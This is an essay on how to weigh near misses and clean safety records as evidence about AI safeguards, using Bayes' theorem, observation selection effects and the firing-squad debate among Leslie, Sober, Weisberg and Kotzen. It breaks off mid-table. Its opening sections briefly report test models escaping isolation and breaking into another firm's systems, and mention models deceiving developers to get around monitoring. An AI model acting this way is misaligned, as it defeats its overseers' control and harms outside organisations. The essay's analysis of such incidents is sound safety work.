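# Does Surviving Close Calls with AI Show That Safety Practice Works?

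## Close calls, safeguards and how evidence is weighed

A close call, which safety engineers mostly call a "near miss", is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. Hospitals, airlines and railways collect close calls to learn from them, and AI companies have begun to publish theirs. People who study close calls keep disagreeing about what they show. Suppose a surgical team prepares to operate on the wrong patient because nobody verified the patient's identity, and someone notices at the last minute. One colleague concludes that the hospital's safeguards work, while another thinks the patient was lucky and that next time nobody will notice.

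The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Near Miss Policy Term Definition* uses almost exactly this case as its example, and its definition is compatible with both colleagues' views. It defines a near miss as something that might have hurt people or made them ill but ended harmlessly "either by chance or through timely intervention".

The same argument is now going on about AI. In July 2026, according to an OpenAI technical report, models being tested at the company escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports that some people at OpenAI regard the breach as a one-off because the test was unusual and controls have improved since, and that they expect later incidents to be less severe. Other AI executives and safety researchers told Mills that they have limited confidence in any company's ability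 to prevent all such behaviour. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, attributed a further set of incidents to security controls that were too weak and model capabilities that grew faster than the company expected. These people are interpreting roughly the same events, so judging whose view is better supported requires fairly exact definitions and a rule for weighing evidence.

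### What counts as a close call, a safeguard and a clean record

Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, asked health workers, regulators and people from other high-reliability industries what makes an event a near miss, and found no clear agreement. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) gives one of the more useful definitions: an act or omission that could have harmed the patient but did not, "as a result of chance, prevention, or mitigation". It also sets out safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf's model of how such an event unfolds. An initial failure, such as nobody checking the patient's wristband, creates a dangerous situation in which the risk is higher but no harm has happened yet. The official barriers, such as a double-check before surgery, then fail to deal with it. Finally, somebody detects the problem, understands it and corrects it in time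 to prevent an injury.

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a dangerous event or limit its harm. For an AI system under test, examples include isolation from the internet, monitoring of the model's behavior, and a person who can halt the run. The definition requires intent, but the last step of van der Schaaf's model is often unplanned. The Institute of Medicine counts these informal recoveries among the strengths of a health care system, because staff make them every day and they often decide whether a patient comes to harm. The colleague who talks of luck would call the same rescue an accident. Under either label, and whether or not anyone wrote the practice down, the hospital can rely on the nurses on that ward if they notice a wrong patient nineteen times out of twenty, but not if they notice one time in three.

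Safety researchers study close calls partly because they are so common. The Institute of Medicine cites estimates that near misses are 7 to 100 times as frequent as harmful events, so even a single hospital department can collect a useful number. But near misses can teach us about accidents only if the two have similar causes, and the Institute of Medicine acknowledges that nobody had firmly established this for health care. Research on railways supported it. A study of medication errors had more mixed results. Modest overdoses were more likely than massive ones to end in harm, because staff were more likely to give them. A ward that studied only the overdoses it caught would therefore see a disproportionate number of massive ones. But the underlying cause, a lack of knowledge about the drug, was similar in both.

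Definitions of an AI incident differ, and the differences have legal consequences. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts "near harm" events as well as harmful ones. The EU's AI Act counts only actual harm as a "serious incident". California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also mostly requires harm, but it makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires harm for an "incident" too, but its *Name it to tame it* also defines an "AI hazard", an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. An agent is an AI model that carries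 out a task over many steps with tools and access to computer systems. If an agent slips out of its test environment without deceiving or hurting anyone, the event could qualify as an OECD hazard and as an entry in the AI Incident Database, but it would not be a serious incident under the AI Act or fit any of California's categories.

A clean record is a stretch of time, or a number of releases or tests, in which nobody observed a catastrophe. It can still include many close calls. Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, and that most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Not all of these were close calls. Some came from exercises in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave, and an escape attempt that could not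 have reached anything outside the test is hardly a close call. But a company could have thousands of real close calls among these incidents and still truthfully say that it has had no catastrophe.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organisations that deploy AI to treat near misses as data about the health of the whole system rather than as isolated anecdotes from users. That seems right, but such data can raise or lower confidence in current safety practice. Here, "confidence in current safety practice" means the probability that present safeguards will hold the next time a dangerous event begins. This differs from how often dangerous events begin. A company that runs fewer risky tests will have fewer escapes, but its safeguards may be no better than before. The next event will also involve a more capable model than the last one did, if Chen is right about the pace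 of improvement.

### The Law of Likelihood and the odds form of Bayes' theorem

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Under the Law of Likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking named, evidence favours one hypothesis over a rival when it is more probable on the first than on the second. The likelihood ratio, which is one likelihood divided by the other, measures how strongly. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favours neither hypothesis.

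The law covers only what a piece of evidence contributes. What somebody should believe afterwards depends also on what they believed before, and Bayes' theorem combines the two. In its odds form, the odds on a hypothesis after the evidence equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before it. With $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the hypotheses and $E$ for the evidence:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

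Here $P(H_1 \mid E)$ is the probability of $H_1$ given $E$.

In a simplified version of the hospital example, the safeguards are either sound and catch 96 of every 100 wrong-patient errors, or weak and catch 32. The hospital then catches an error. The likelihood of that catch is 0.96 if the safeguards are sound and 0.32 if they are weak, so the ratio is 3. A colleague who started with even odds should now have odds of 3 to 1 that the safeguards are sound, which is a probability of 75%. That colleague's confidence, the probability that the safeguards will hold next time, rises from 64% (halfway between 96 and 32) to 80% (three quarters of 96 plus one quarter of 32).

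The other colleague may have started with odds of 1 to 10 that the safeguards were sound, perhaps after years of watching people skip the checks. The same ratio of 3 moves those odds to 3 to 10, raising confidence from about 9% to about 23%. Both colleagues have handled the evidence correctly, and they still disagree. Much of the disagreement over a close call may come from different starting odds, and going over the event again won't resolve that part.

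The bare fact that no disaster happened is usually much weaker evidence that safeguards work than an account of why it didn't happen. Luck can also explain a harmless ending, so we need to consider how likely that ending would be if the safeguards were useless. Suppose we know only that an agent escaped from its test environment and nothing bad followed. Most escapes may end harmlessly anyway, because the agent finds nothing worth breaking into. If 95% of escapes end harmlessly when the safeguards are useless and 99% when they work, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.95, or about 1.04. Starting from even odds, this raises the probability that the safeguards work from 50% to about 51%. A record that a monitor raised an alarm and an engineer stopped the run would be stronger evidence, since useless safeguards would seldom produce that.

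The numbers in these examples are invented, and in practice people have to estimate them, often from very little information. There is also a theoretical problem, because Hacking himself came to doubt that a likelihood ratio means the same thing in every application. A ratio of 3 might represent more evidence in one problem than in another. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) accepts the problem but argues that proper calibration can solve it.

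 Bayes' theorem gets around the difficulty for present purposes, because there the ratio has a fixed job, which is to multiply the odds.

### Eddington's net and observation selection effects

Likelihoods also depend on how someone obtained the evidence. The standard illustration comes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington's *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), which imagines an ichthyologist, a scientist who studies fish, casting a net into the ocean and examining the catch. The ichthyologist concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller creatures and that the net isn't fit to catch them. The ichthyologist replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish," in the passage as the University of St Andrews reproduces it.

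Eddington was making a point about physics, with the net standing for the senses and concepts through which physicists get their knowledge. The philosopher Elliott Sober later used the story to study evidence in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), and widened the holes to ten inches. Suppose you take ten fish from a lake with such a net and all ten are longer than ten inches. One hypothesis is that every fish in the lake is that long, and the other is that half of them are shorter. Given that you caught ten fish, the net guaranteed that they would all be long, so the evidence has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses and the likelihood ratio is 1. Now suppose the net catches fish of every size equally well. If half the fish are short, the chance of drawing ten long ones in a row is one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. The same catch now gives a likelihood ratio of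 1,024 in favour of the first hypothesis.

An observation selection effect is a distortion of this kind, which arises when the way evidence was gathered limits what could be observed. It doesn't necessarily undermine every conclusion drawn from that evidence. Eddington's net selects creatures by size and not by whether they have gills, so the ichthyologist's conclusion about gills is better supported than the one about size. Anyone assessing a safety record therefore has to ask what the method of collection selects for. A register that admits only realised harm will contain no near misses, however many there were, and a regulator who found their absence reassuring would be repeating the ichthyologist's mistake.

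The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term more narrowly. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the fishing net is an ordinary selection effect, and an *observation* selection effect arises only because somebody has to exist to have the evidence. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a story from Francis Bacon. A man in a temple looks at pictures of people who made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck, and asks "where are they painted that were drowned after their vows?" The collection is badly biased, but it does not show an observation selection effect in Bostrom's sense, because someone on shore could have counted the missing sailors, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to count the dead. The wider sense is more useful for safety records, which are subject to both kinds of effect, but the narrow one identifies the cases that philosophers find hard, such as John Leslie's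 story of a prisoner who survives a firing squad.

Selection can also make evidence stronger. Hacking described a gambler who walks into a room, sees a double six and wrongly concludes that there have probably been many rolls already. The roll the gambler happened to see had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six, however many came before it. *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, another chapter by Bostrom, changes the story so that the gambler has to wait outside until a double six comes up. The probability of getting in is then about 3% on a night with one roll and about 94% on a night with a hundred. For a gambler who knows the rule, being let in therefore favours a hundred rolls over one by a ratio of about 34. An investigator whom a company calls only when an agent has escaped is in much the same position. The call is some evidence that the company has run a great many tests, or that escapes are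 common, and the investigator would miss this by studying only the escape itself.

When you judge a close call or a clean record, you can take the remaining questions in this order. Does your own survival count as evidence? What should you take as given before you work out the likelihoods? Does a record that only survivors could keep make the danger look smaller than it was? How much can a record without catastrophe show, even if it is complete? In a particular close call, what failed and what held? How many other close calls did nobody see or report? And how do people misread near misses even when they have the facts?

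## Deciding whether your own survival counts as evidence

A prisoner faces a firing squad of twelve expert marksmen. Each fires twelve rounds, and all 144 shots miss. The prisoner says that this needs no explanation, because if they had hit him he wouldn't be there to wonder about it.

The philosopher John Leslie devised the story to show that this is a bad answer. His squad had fifty sharpshooters, according to Rolston's (1991) review of the book that contains the story. The twelve marksmen and their 144 shots come from a retelling by the philosopher Richard Swinburne. The argument is the same with either number of shooters. Experts almost never all miss a man standing in front of them, so the prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss. Perhaps somebody bribed them, or the government staged a mock execution to frighten him.

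Bayes' theorem supports the suspicion. Suppose that before the shooting the prisoner thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the marksmen meant to miss. Suppose also that he was almost certain to live if they meant to miss, but had only a 1 in a million chance if they meant to kill him. The likelihood ratio is then about a million. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 that they meant to miss, so he should now be about 99.9% sure that they did.

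A million may look like a number picked for effect, but for this squad it is modest. Even if each shot had a 91% chance of missing, which would be disgraceful for an expert, all 144 would miss only about once in 800,000 executions. (This assumes that one miss doesn't make the next more likely, which turns out to be important.)

### What Leslie was arguing against

Leslie's real subject was cosmology, and *Observership in Cosmology* (Leslie, 1983) collects claims by physicists that the universe could very easily have been lifeless. One claim is that if the early universe's expansion rate had differed by one part in a million million, the universe would have flown apart or collapsed too soon for life. Another is that a one per cent change in the strong nuclear force would have prevented carbon from forming in any quantity. Leslie grants that some of these claims are doubtful but finds them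 impressive together and thinks they call for an explanation. One possible explanation is God. Another is that a great many universes exist with different conditions, so a few were bound to suit life.

Many philosophers thought that we shouldn't be surprised to observe a universe friendly to life, and needn't explain it, because we couldn't have observed a hostile one. Leslie calls this one of philosophers' "muddled counter-arguments". The firing squad example shows the muddle, because the prisoner reasons in the same way and has clearly missed something.

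The prisoner's remark starts from a truth. Leslie uses the term "Anthropic Principle" to mean that we could not be observing the universe if it were hostile to life. The universe must therefore be compatible with observers, but this doesn't mean it was bound to contain any. Leslie compares us to rabbits in a field. A rabbit that looks around can be sure that the countryside is not "one big minefield", but it can't conclude that rabbits were certain to survive there. Likewise, the prisoner can be sure that the squad didn't kill him, but he can't infer from this how likely it was to do so.

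Another of Leslie's parables, which Rolston also mentions, makes the gap easier to see. A fishing apparatus can catch only fish that are exactly 23.2576 inches long, and that happens to be the length of every fish in the lake. The apparatus explains why you caught no fish of any other length, but not why you caught one at all, since in most lakes it would catch nothing. Catching a fish is therefore a reason to think that this lake is unusual.

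Leslie allowed the prisoner one explanation besides intention, the counterpart of many universes: there might have been so many executions that an accidental escape was bound to happen somewhere. This explanation works better for a newspaper reader than for the prisoner. If a million squads each have a 1 in a million chance of missing by accident, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will, so a reader who learns that some prisoner somewhere has survived can reasonably attribute it to the number of attempts. But the prisoner's own chance was 1 in a million however many other people faced squads that year. If he explained his own survival by the number of other executions, he would be making the mistake Hacking's gambler made about the double six. Anyone who picks the most alarming escape out of a large file of AI incidents is in the newspaper reader's position, and should ask how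 many incidents the file contained.

### Sober's objection

Elliott Sober came to the prisoner's defence in *The Design Argument* (2004). Sober wanted to show that the fine-tuning of the universe is no evidence for a designer, and accepted that the same reasoning would apply to the firing squad. It goes like this:

1. Survival is more probable if the marksmen meant to miss than if they meant to kill. On the face of it, survival therefore favours the hypothesis that they meant to miss.
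2. But anyone who works out how probable an observation was must allow for how they came to make it, as with Eddington's net, which could bring up only long fish.
3. The prisoner could observe that he had survived. He could never observe that he had died.
4. He must therefore add to each hypothesis that he will observe his own survival.
5. Once he has added this, survival has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, and so it favours neither.

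In symbols, let $S$ stand for the prisoner's survival, $M$ for the hypothesis that the marksmen meant to miss, and $K$ for the hypothesis that they meant to kill. Let $A$ be the added assumption, "I will observe that I survive". The likelihood ratio was a million before the prisoner added it, and now it is:

$$\frac{P(S \mid M, A)}{P(S \mid K, A)} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

Multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them. If a prisoner can use his survival only in this way, then after hearing 144 bullets go past, he should still be 99.9% sure that twelve experts were trying to kill him.

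Sober saw that this sounds wrong, and argued that the prisoner could still reach the sensible conclusion by using frequencies. Suppose the prisoner knows that of a million past executions, 1,000 were mock ones, which everybody survived, and 999,000 were real ones, which one person survived by accident. The squad meant to miss in the case of 1,000 of the 1,001 survivors, so the prisoner, knowing he survived, can be 99.9% sure that his squad meant to miss too. He reaches this conclusion from the frequencies alone, without comparing likelihoods. The cosmologist can't do the same, because nobody has records of how other universes came about. Sober could therefore agree with common sense about the squad and still reject the argument for a designer.

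These two positions are hard to keep apart, however. The records give the same 99.9% as the original calculation because they contain the same likelihoods. All 1,000 prisoners whose squads meant to miss survived, as did one of the 999,000 whose squads meant to kill, so the first survival rate is roughly a million times the second. Before the shooting, when the prisoner knows only that he is about to face a squad, the chance based on the records that it means to miss is 1 in 1,000. Afterwards it is 99.9%, and all he has learned in between is that he is alive. If learning this took him from one figure to the other, his survival was very strong evidence.

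### The prisoner and the bystander

Sober did not apply the objection to bystanders. A woman watching from the prison wall could have seen the prisoner live or die, so she can use the likelihood ratio of a million. If she began with the same odds as the prisoner, she will now be about 99.9% sure that the marksmen meant to miss.

Most people who assess close calls with AI are bystanders in this sense. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had done terrible damage there, the staff of both companies and the press would still have been around to describe it. So even on Sober's 2004 view, they may treat the actual outcome as evidence, however strong or weak that evidence is. The objection applies only to a catastrophe that would leave nobody to assess it. If the objection is right about human extinction, the bare fact that AI has not killed everyone would be no evidence about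 how likely AI is to do so, even after a century of living with far more powerful systems.

The contrast is also strange in the original case. Imagine that the woman climbs down from the wall and talks with the prisoner. They agree that he is alive, and they agree about how well the marksmen shoot and how often governments stage mock executions. She tells him that the squad must have meant to miss. He replies that she can soundly conclude this from his survival, but he can't. By the logic of the objection, he can't treat her report as new evidence either, because he could have heard it only if he had survived.

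### Weisberg's reply

Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, argues that the prisoner and the bystander should agree. Weisberg says that Sober's view would force us to reject obviously correct everyday inferences, and that it rests on a confusion about what the prisoner should treat as background when working out the likelihoods.

Sober's calculation assumed that the prisoner could take for granted "I will observe that I survive". But the prisoner doesn't know this as the marksmen raise their rifles, and he expects to observe nothing in a moment. He knows only the weaker claim "if I observe whether I survive, I will observe that I did". This is true even if the squad kills him, just as "if it rains, I will take my umbrella" can be true on a day when it stays dry. The weaker claim rules out his observing that he is dead, but it doesn't rule out his dying.

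Call the weaker statement $C$. It is true whatever the marksmen intend, so adding it to a hypothesis changes nothing:

$$P(S \mid K, C) = P(S \mid K) = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The likelihood of survival if they meant to miss also stays close to 1, so the ratio is again a million. Sober's stronger statement $A$ raises both likelihoods to 1, but only because it already includes the prisoner's survival. You could make any evidence worthless this way. A detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints on a gun could add "I will find these fingerprints" to every theory of the murder, and all the theories would then fit the fingerprints equally well.

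The prisoner and the bystander now get the same probabilities. If the squad means to kill, there is a 1 in a million chance that the bystander will see the prisoner alive afterwards, and the same chance that he will find himself alive. If he had died, she would have seen a body and he would have seen nothing, but that difference doesn't change the probability of what they did observe under either hypothesis.

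The prisoner could check this by writing himself a note before the shooting. He can already work out that if he survives, the odds will be about 1,000 to 1 that the squad meant to miss. If he then survives and refuses to believe it, he is abandoning that conclusion even though he has learned only that he survived, which he had already taken into account. A company can write the same kind of note before a risky test, recording what it would conclude from a harmless result. This is good practice anyway, since before a test people find it much easier to admit that a harmless result would show little.

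Frequency data can't rescue Sober's position, because some cases have none. Weisberg uses an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which nobody has tested the squad's guns, and the prisoner has no records of who survived such guns and why. The squad fires, and he lives. Surely he can now conclude that the guns are probably less deadly than he feared. Suppose he initially thought the guns were equally likely to be duds that never kill or deadly guns that kill 99 times in 100. Survival has a probability of 1 if they are duds and 0.01 if they are deadly, so it raises the odds that they are duds from even to 100 to 1. On Sober's account, the odds would stay even, and without frequency data the prisoner should fear the next volley as much as the first, even after surviving ten.

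Arntzenius's squad, with its untested guns, is a closer match for a new AI system than the ordinary squad is, because nobody has a long record of what such a system does when it escapes control. The prisoner has to guess at his likelihoods, and another prisoner might reasonably guess differently, but neither should ignore the result of the volley. So we can reason about probabilities without a long record or repeatable events, though some people think we can't. Leslie had already rejected the cosmological form of their argument, which holds that the universe's suitability for life can't be improbable because there is only one universe and probability applies only where things can repeat.

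A patient who is still awake ten minutes after receiving a general anaesthetic can conclude that the dose was probably too small. Being awake is evidence of this even though she could never have observed that she was unconscious, and it gives her good reason to speak up before the surgeon begins.

Weisberg seems to be right about the firing squad, and in 2009 Sober gave up his 2004 verdict on the prisoner. Weisberg also concluded that the fine-tuning of the universe can count as evidence for a designer, or at least that an observation selection effect doesn't prevent it. The strength of that evidence would depend on likelihoods that are far harder to estimate than a marksman's aim.

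### The survivors' reunion

Sober gave one more example on the prisoner's side, in which a thousand survivors of firing squads are assembled in one place. Each can truthfully report "I survived", but only survivors could be there, so their reports don't show that firing squads are usually harmless. If a thousand such reports aren't evidence, it is hard to see why the lone prisoner's report would be.

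Weisberg also discusses this reunion, which is a biased sample, but the prisoner's own survival is not. Suppose that in a merciful country squads deliberately miss half of all prisoners, while in a deadly country they always mean to kill and one prisoner in a million survives by accident. A visitor who doesn't know which country he is in goes to a reunion and talks to the guests. Every guest will say "I survived" in either country, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the visitor learns nothing about how the squads behave. A prisoner who is about to face a squad, and who also doesn't know which country he is in, has a one in two chance of surviving in the merciful country and a one in a million chance in the deadly one. If he lives, his survival favours the merciful country by a ratio of 500,000 to 1.

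The visitor met people in a room that only survivors could enter, so they were there because they had survived. The prisoner didn't select his own case on the basis of survival. He was already standing against the wall before anybody fired, and it would have been his case even if he had died.

The reunion is still uncomfortable. Suppose this is in fact the deadly country. After a billion executions there would be about a thousand lucky survivors, and every one of them who reasoned as the prisoner does would wrongly conclude that the country was merciful. It is disturbing that a method of reasoning could mislead every survivor who used it, and this probably explains much of the example's appeal.

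Strong evidence can still mislead, so what matters is how often it does. In the deadly country, the method misleads one prisoner in a million, while in the merciful country half of all prisoners survive to use it and reach the truth. A prisoner who had no idea which country he was in and then survives should therefore strongly favor the merciful one. He might still be one of the misled survivors in the deadly country. Those survivors are easy to find only because the reunion gathers all of them in one room and leaves out the people the squads killed.

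The visitor could learn more by asking the organisers how many people had faced a squad. A thousand survivors out of 2,000 would suggest that squads often spare people, while a thousand out of a billion would suggest that they almost never do. The same question applies at a conference where AI developers describe tests that went wrong but ended well. If developers whose tests ended badly have gone out of business or can't speak for legal reasons, the audience is hearing only from survivors, as the visitor was. Each speaker may still have learned something from the escape.

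You can tell the two situations apart by asking whether you would still be looking at the case if it had ended badly. A company that decides in advance to assess every test it runs can count the harmless endings as evidence. If it instead looks back and writes up only the tests that ended harmlessly, it can't use them to estimate how often tests end well, because it chose them for their endings.

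Our survival so far can count as evidence about the danger, in the same way as the prisoner's, because humanity would be on the list of species exposed to AI whether or not it had survived. If we had gone extinct, nobody would be left to observe it, but the prisoner couldn't have observed his own death either, and the reply to Sober doesn't require that he could.

### What survival leaves open

Survival is stronger evidence the less likely it seemed. The ratio in the firing squad case is a million only because death seemed nearly certain. When a harmless ending was likely anyway, as with the escaped agent that finds nothing worth breaking into, the ratio is close to 1 and survival is very weak evidence.

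Even when survival is strong evidence, it doesn't show what kept you alive. The prisoner has so far considered only two hypotheses, but a squad that means to kill can also fail for a reason that affects every gun at once, such as somebody loading blanks by mistake. The earlier figure of 1 miss in 800,000 assumed that each shot was an independent chance to hit. If all the rifles hold blanks, 144 shots are no more dangerous than one. Suppose the prisoner had put the chance of such a mistake at 1 in 10,000. His three hypotheses then compare as follows.

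| Hypothesis | Probability before the shooting | Chance of surviving if true | Probability after surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| They meant to miss | 0.1% | about 100% | about 91% |
| They meant to kill, but somebody loaded blanks | 0.01% | about 100% | about 9% |
| They meant to kill with live rounds | 99.89% | 1 in a million | about 0.1% |

The prisoner can be 99.9% sure that the squad was much less dangerous than it looked. But he was equally likely to survive whether the squad was merciful or had blanks, so his survival doesn't help him choose between those explanations. He thought mercy ten times as likely as blanks before the shooting, and he should still think so. The same million-to-one ratio would support the hypothesis that a guardian angel deflected the bullets, and that hypothesis remains unlikely only if he thought it extremely unlikely beforehand.

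The choice becomes urgent if the governor orders another execution for the next morning, with the same marksmen and fresh ammunition. If the marksmen meant to miss the first time and still do, the prisoner will live. If somebody loaded blanks by mistake the first time, he will almost certainly die, because nobody is likely to repeat the mistake. His chance of surviving the second execution is about 91%, even though he is 99.9% confident that he was never in much danger at the first.

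Another prisoner might come from a country where mock executions are almost unheard of, and start with a 1 in a million chance that the squad meant to miss. He has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of blanks and survives the same 144 misses. He too can be about 99% sure that the squad was never much of a threat to him that day. But he should think that blanks almost certainly saved him, and that his chance of surviving the next morning is about 1%. An AI company in his position would have strong evidence that its last close call was never likely to end in disaster, but almost no reason to expect to survive the next one.

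## Deciding what to treat as already given

In the 2009 paper with the ten-inch fishing net, Sober withdrew his conclusion about the prisoner and credited Weisberg with changing his mind. He still held that physical constants suitable for life are no evidence for a designer, because anybody who looks at the constants is bound to find them suitable. But the prisoner, if he finds anything, is also bound to find himself alive, so Sober needed a difference between the two cases, and he chose the order of events.

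### When the observer was already alive

Suppose the squad takes aim at noon and fires, and a minute later the prisoner notices that he is alive. He can take for granted that he was alive at noon, but that doesn't determine whether he would survive the next minute. His survival is still a million times as likely if the squad meant to miss as if it meant to kill him, so he can conclude that it probably meant to miss.

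We can apply the same times to the constants. Anyone who wonders about them at noon is alive at noon, so the constants must permit life then. Because the constants don't change, they will also permit life at 12:01. An observer who takes her own existence at noon as given has therefore already assumed what she was going to offer as evidence. Given that she exists at noon, the probability that the constants permit life is 1, whether a designer or chance set them.

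Sober allows for an unusual theory on which the constants could change between suitable and unsuitable for life from one moment to the next. Living through another minute would be some evidence against that theory. But people who argue for a designer are usually arguing against the ordinary theory, on which chance set the constants once and they have not changed since.

Behind both verdicts is a general rule. Let $E$ be the evidence and $I$ what you know about the process by which you got it, such as the size of the holes in your net. Then $E$ favours $H_1$ over $H_2$ if and only if

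$$P(E \mid H_1, I) > P(E \mid H_2, I)$$

People who live through a dangerous event with AI are in the prisoner's position. Suppose a future model escapes its developer's control for a week, with the means to kill everybody, and nobody dies. The survivors can take for granted that they were alive when it escaped, but that leaves open whether they would be alive a week later. So they can count their survival as evidence about how dangerous the model was, which Sober's 2004 view would have ruled out.

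### Where to draw the line

Sober's rule works only if $I$ excludes the observation itself. Otherwise all evidence becomes worthless, as it did for the detective who added the fingerprints to every theory of the murder.

The warning is clearly right, but it's hard to say how much else should be left out of $I$. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, calls this the line-drawing problem. Suppose your net has holes small enough to catch fish of any size, and you pull up a large one. That is evidence that the lake contains mostly large fish. The size of the holes is a fact about how you got the evidence, so it belongs in $I$. But the process also brought up a large fish, and if you include that fact in $I$ too, the catch no longer supports any conclusion about the lake. Sober wanted to include all the information about the process, while Weisberg wanted to include only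 conditional statements about what you couldn't have observed. Kotzen thinks the question they were both trying to answer should not have been asked.

One of Kotzen's examples is a problem for the test with times. Just after fertilization, doctors put the egg that was to become you in a petri dish. Nobody knows whether they then stored it carefully or threw it around the lab, which would very probably have damaged it badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you had a 90% chance of being born if they were careful and a 1% chance if they weren't. Your existence is surely evidence, by a ratio of 90 to 1, that they were careful.

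By Sober's test, it gives you no evidence, because the egg had already come through safely before you could observe anything. But a retired lab technician who passes you in the street could use the ratio of 90, because you might never have been there to pass. So the disagreement between the prisoner and the woman on the prison wall, which Weisberg seemed to have settled, returns whenever the danger came before the observer existed.

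Kotzen's solution is to treat information about the process as just another piece of evidence. Instead of assuming $I$ when you work out how probable $E$ was, you ask how probable $E$ and $I$ were together:

$$P(E, I \mid H) = P(E \mid I, H) \times P(I \mid H)$$

Sober's rule uses only the first factor on the right. This does no harm in Eddington's story, because the ichthyologist was equally likely to own that net whatever lived in the sea, so the second factor cancels out. It doesn't cancel for the prisoner. If he puts "I am here after the shooting" into $I$, the second factor is about 1 if the squad meant to miss and 1 in a million if it meant to kill. With both factors included, the likelihood ratio is about a million however he divides his information between $E$ and $I$, so he doesn't have to decide what to treat as already given.

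The second factor can matter even when nobody's life is at stake. Kotzen imagines a research assistant who knows what is in the lake and wants you to catch a typical fish. You know that the assistant will bring you a net with large holes if most of the fish are large, and one with small holes otherwise. The assistant brings the net with large holes, and you catch a large fish. You were bound to catch a large one with that net, so on Sober's rule you have learned nothing about the lake. But you could already infer from the assistant's choice of net that most of the fish are large.

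Schell (2014), in *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy*, agrees with Kotzen here and holds that the background in such arguments must be sparse enough not to entail that life exists.

I think the dispute is smaller than it looks, because Sober's ratio correctly measures what $E$ adds for somebody who has already updated their odds on $I$. A prisoner who has reached odds of 1,000 to 1 because he survived the shooting should not multiply them by another million when he notices that he is alive. Kotzen agrees that $E$ adds nothing once you have counted $I$. The mistake is to condition the likelihoods on $I$ but then multiply by the odds you held before you knew $I$, which leaves the factor of a million out of the calculation.

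For AI, the two accounts differ only about dangers that occurred before the person weighing the evidence was born. Suppose the week-long escape happens in 2030, and a woman born in 2035 reads about it at school. On Sober's test, her parents may count humanity's survival as evidence about the model but she may not, though all three know the same history. Under Kotzen's rule, they can agree. Suppose one hypothesis gave humanity a 100% chance of surviving that week and another gave it 50%, and that her chance of being born if humanity survived was a tiny number $b$ on either hypothesis. Her existence then has a probability of $b$ on the first hypothesis and $b/2$ on the second. The ratio is 2 whatever the value of $b$, the same as for her parents.

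One drawback of treating my existence as evidence is that it might seem to favour any theory on which more people exist, since that gives me more chances to be one of them. Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" uses this reasoning to settle a question in physics without an experiment, choosing the theory that implies a trillion times as many observers as its rival. Kotzen regards such cases as complex and leaves them open. They don't undermine the woman's conclusion, which assumes only that $b$ is the same on both hypotheses.

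### Whether the squad's purpose matters

Another way to defend the verdict on the universe is to insist that everyone reason from a single perspective. From my own perspective, it is a logical truth that the world is compatible with my existence, so I have nothing to explain. The defender agrees that the prisoner should still suspect the marksmen, but for a different reason. We know that a firing squad is meant to kill, so whether the prisoner lives is the important question for both him and a bystander. Nobody knows whether the universe has a purpose, so a person who asks why it permits life has already assumed that life is what matters. An alien too strange to fit our definition of life would instead ask why the physical constants suit creatures like itself.

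This gives the right answer about the squad, but purpose doesn't seem to be the reason. Suppose a hiker in thick fog hears a rockslide, which could be a handful of rocks or thousands, and none of them hits her. She can conclude that there were probably only a few, even though nobody aimed them. Many close calls with AI are more like the rockslide than the squad. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers to finish a coding task isn't trying to hurt the patients, and it would be odd if we could learn something from the patients' survival only when the agent was trying to hurt them.

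The alien is more useful. You can find something striking in nearly any outcome if you choose what to look for afterward, so a company should decide what counts as a catastrophe before it examines its record.

### Evidence you have always had

The 2035 schoolgirl has never been unsure whether humanity survived 2030. If she already gives its survival a probability of 1, Bayes' theorem seems to imply that she can't use it as evidence, because learning something you were certain of can't change your other beliefs. Anybody who reasons about the constants has the same difficulty.

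Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and it applies to much more than survival. Monton (2006) gives the standard example in *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts by 5,600 seconds of arc per century. Astronomers knew this before Einstein proposed general relativity, but they still took it as support for the theory. If old evidence were worthless, the shift could not have supported the theory.

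Monton also has an example that involves the observer's own existence. God shows you a closed box and says that it contains either a black ball or a white one, so you think white is 50% likely. God then explains how the ball got there. A random number from 1 to 20 determined both its colour and whether the universe would permit life:

| Number | Universe | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | No life | Black |
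| 10 | No life | White |
| 11 to 19 | Life | White |
| 20 | Life | Black |

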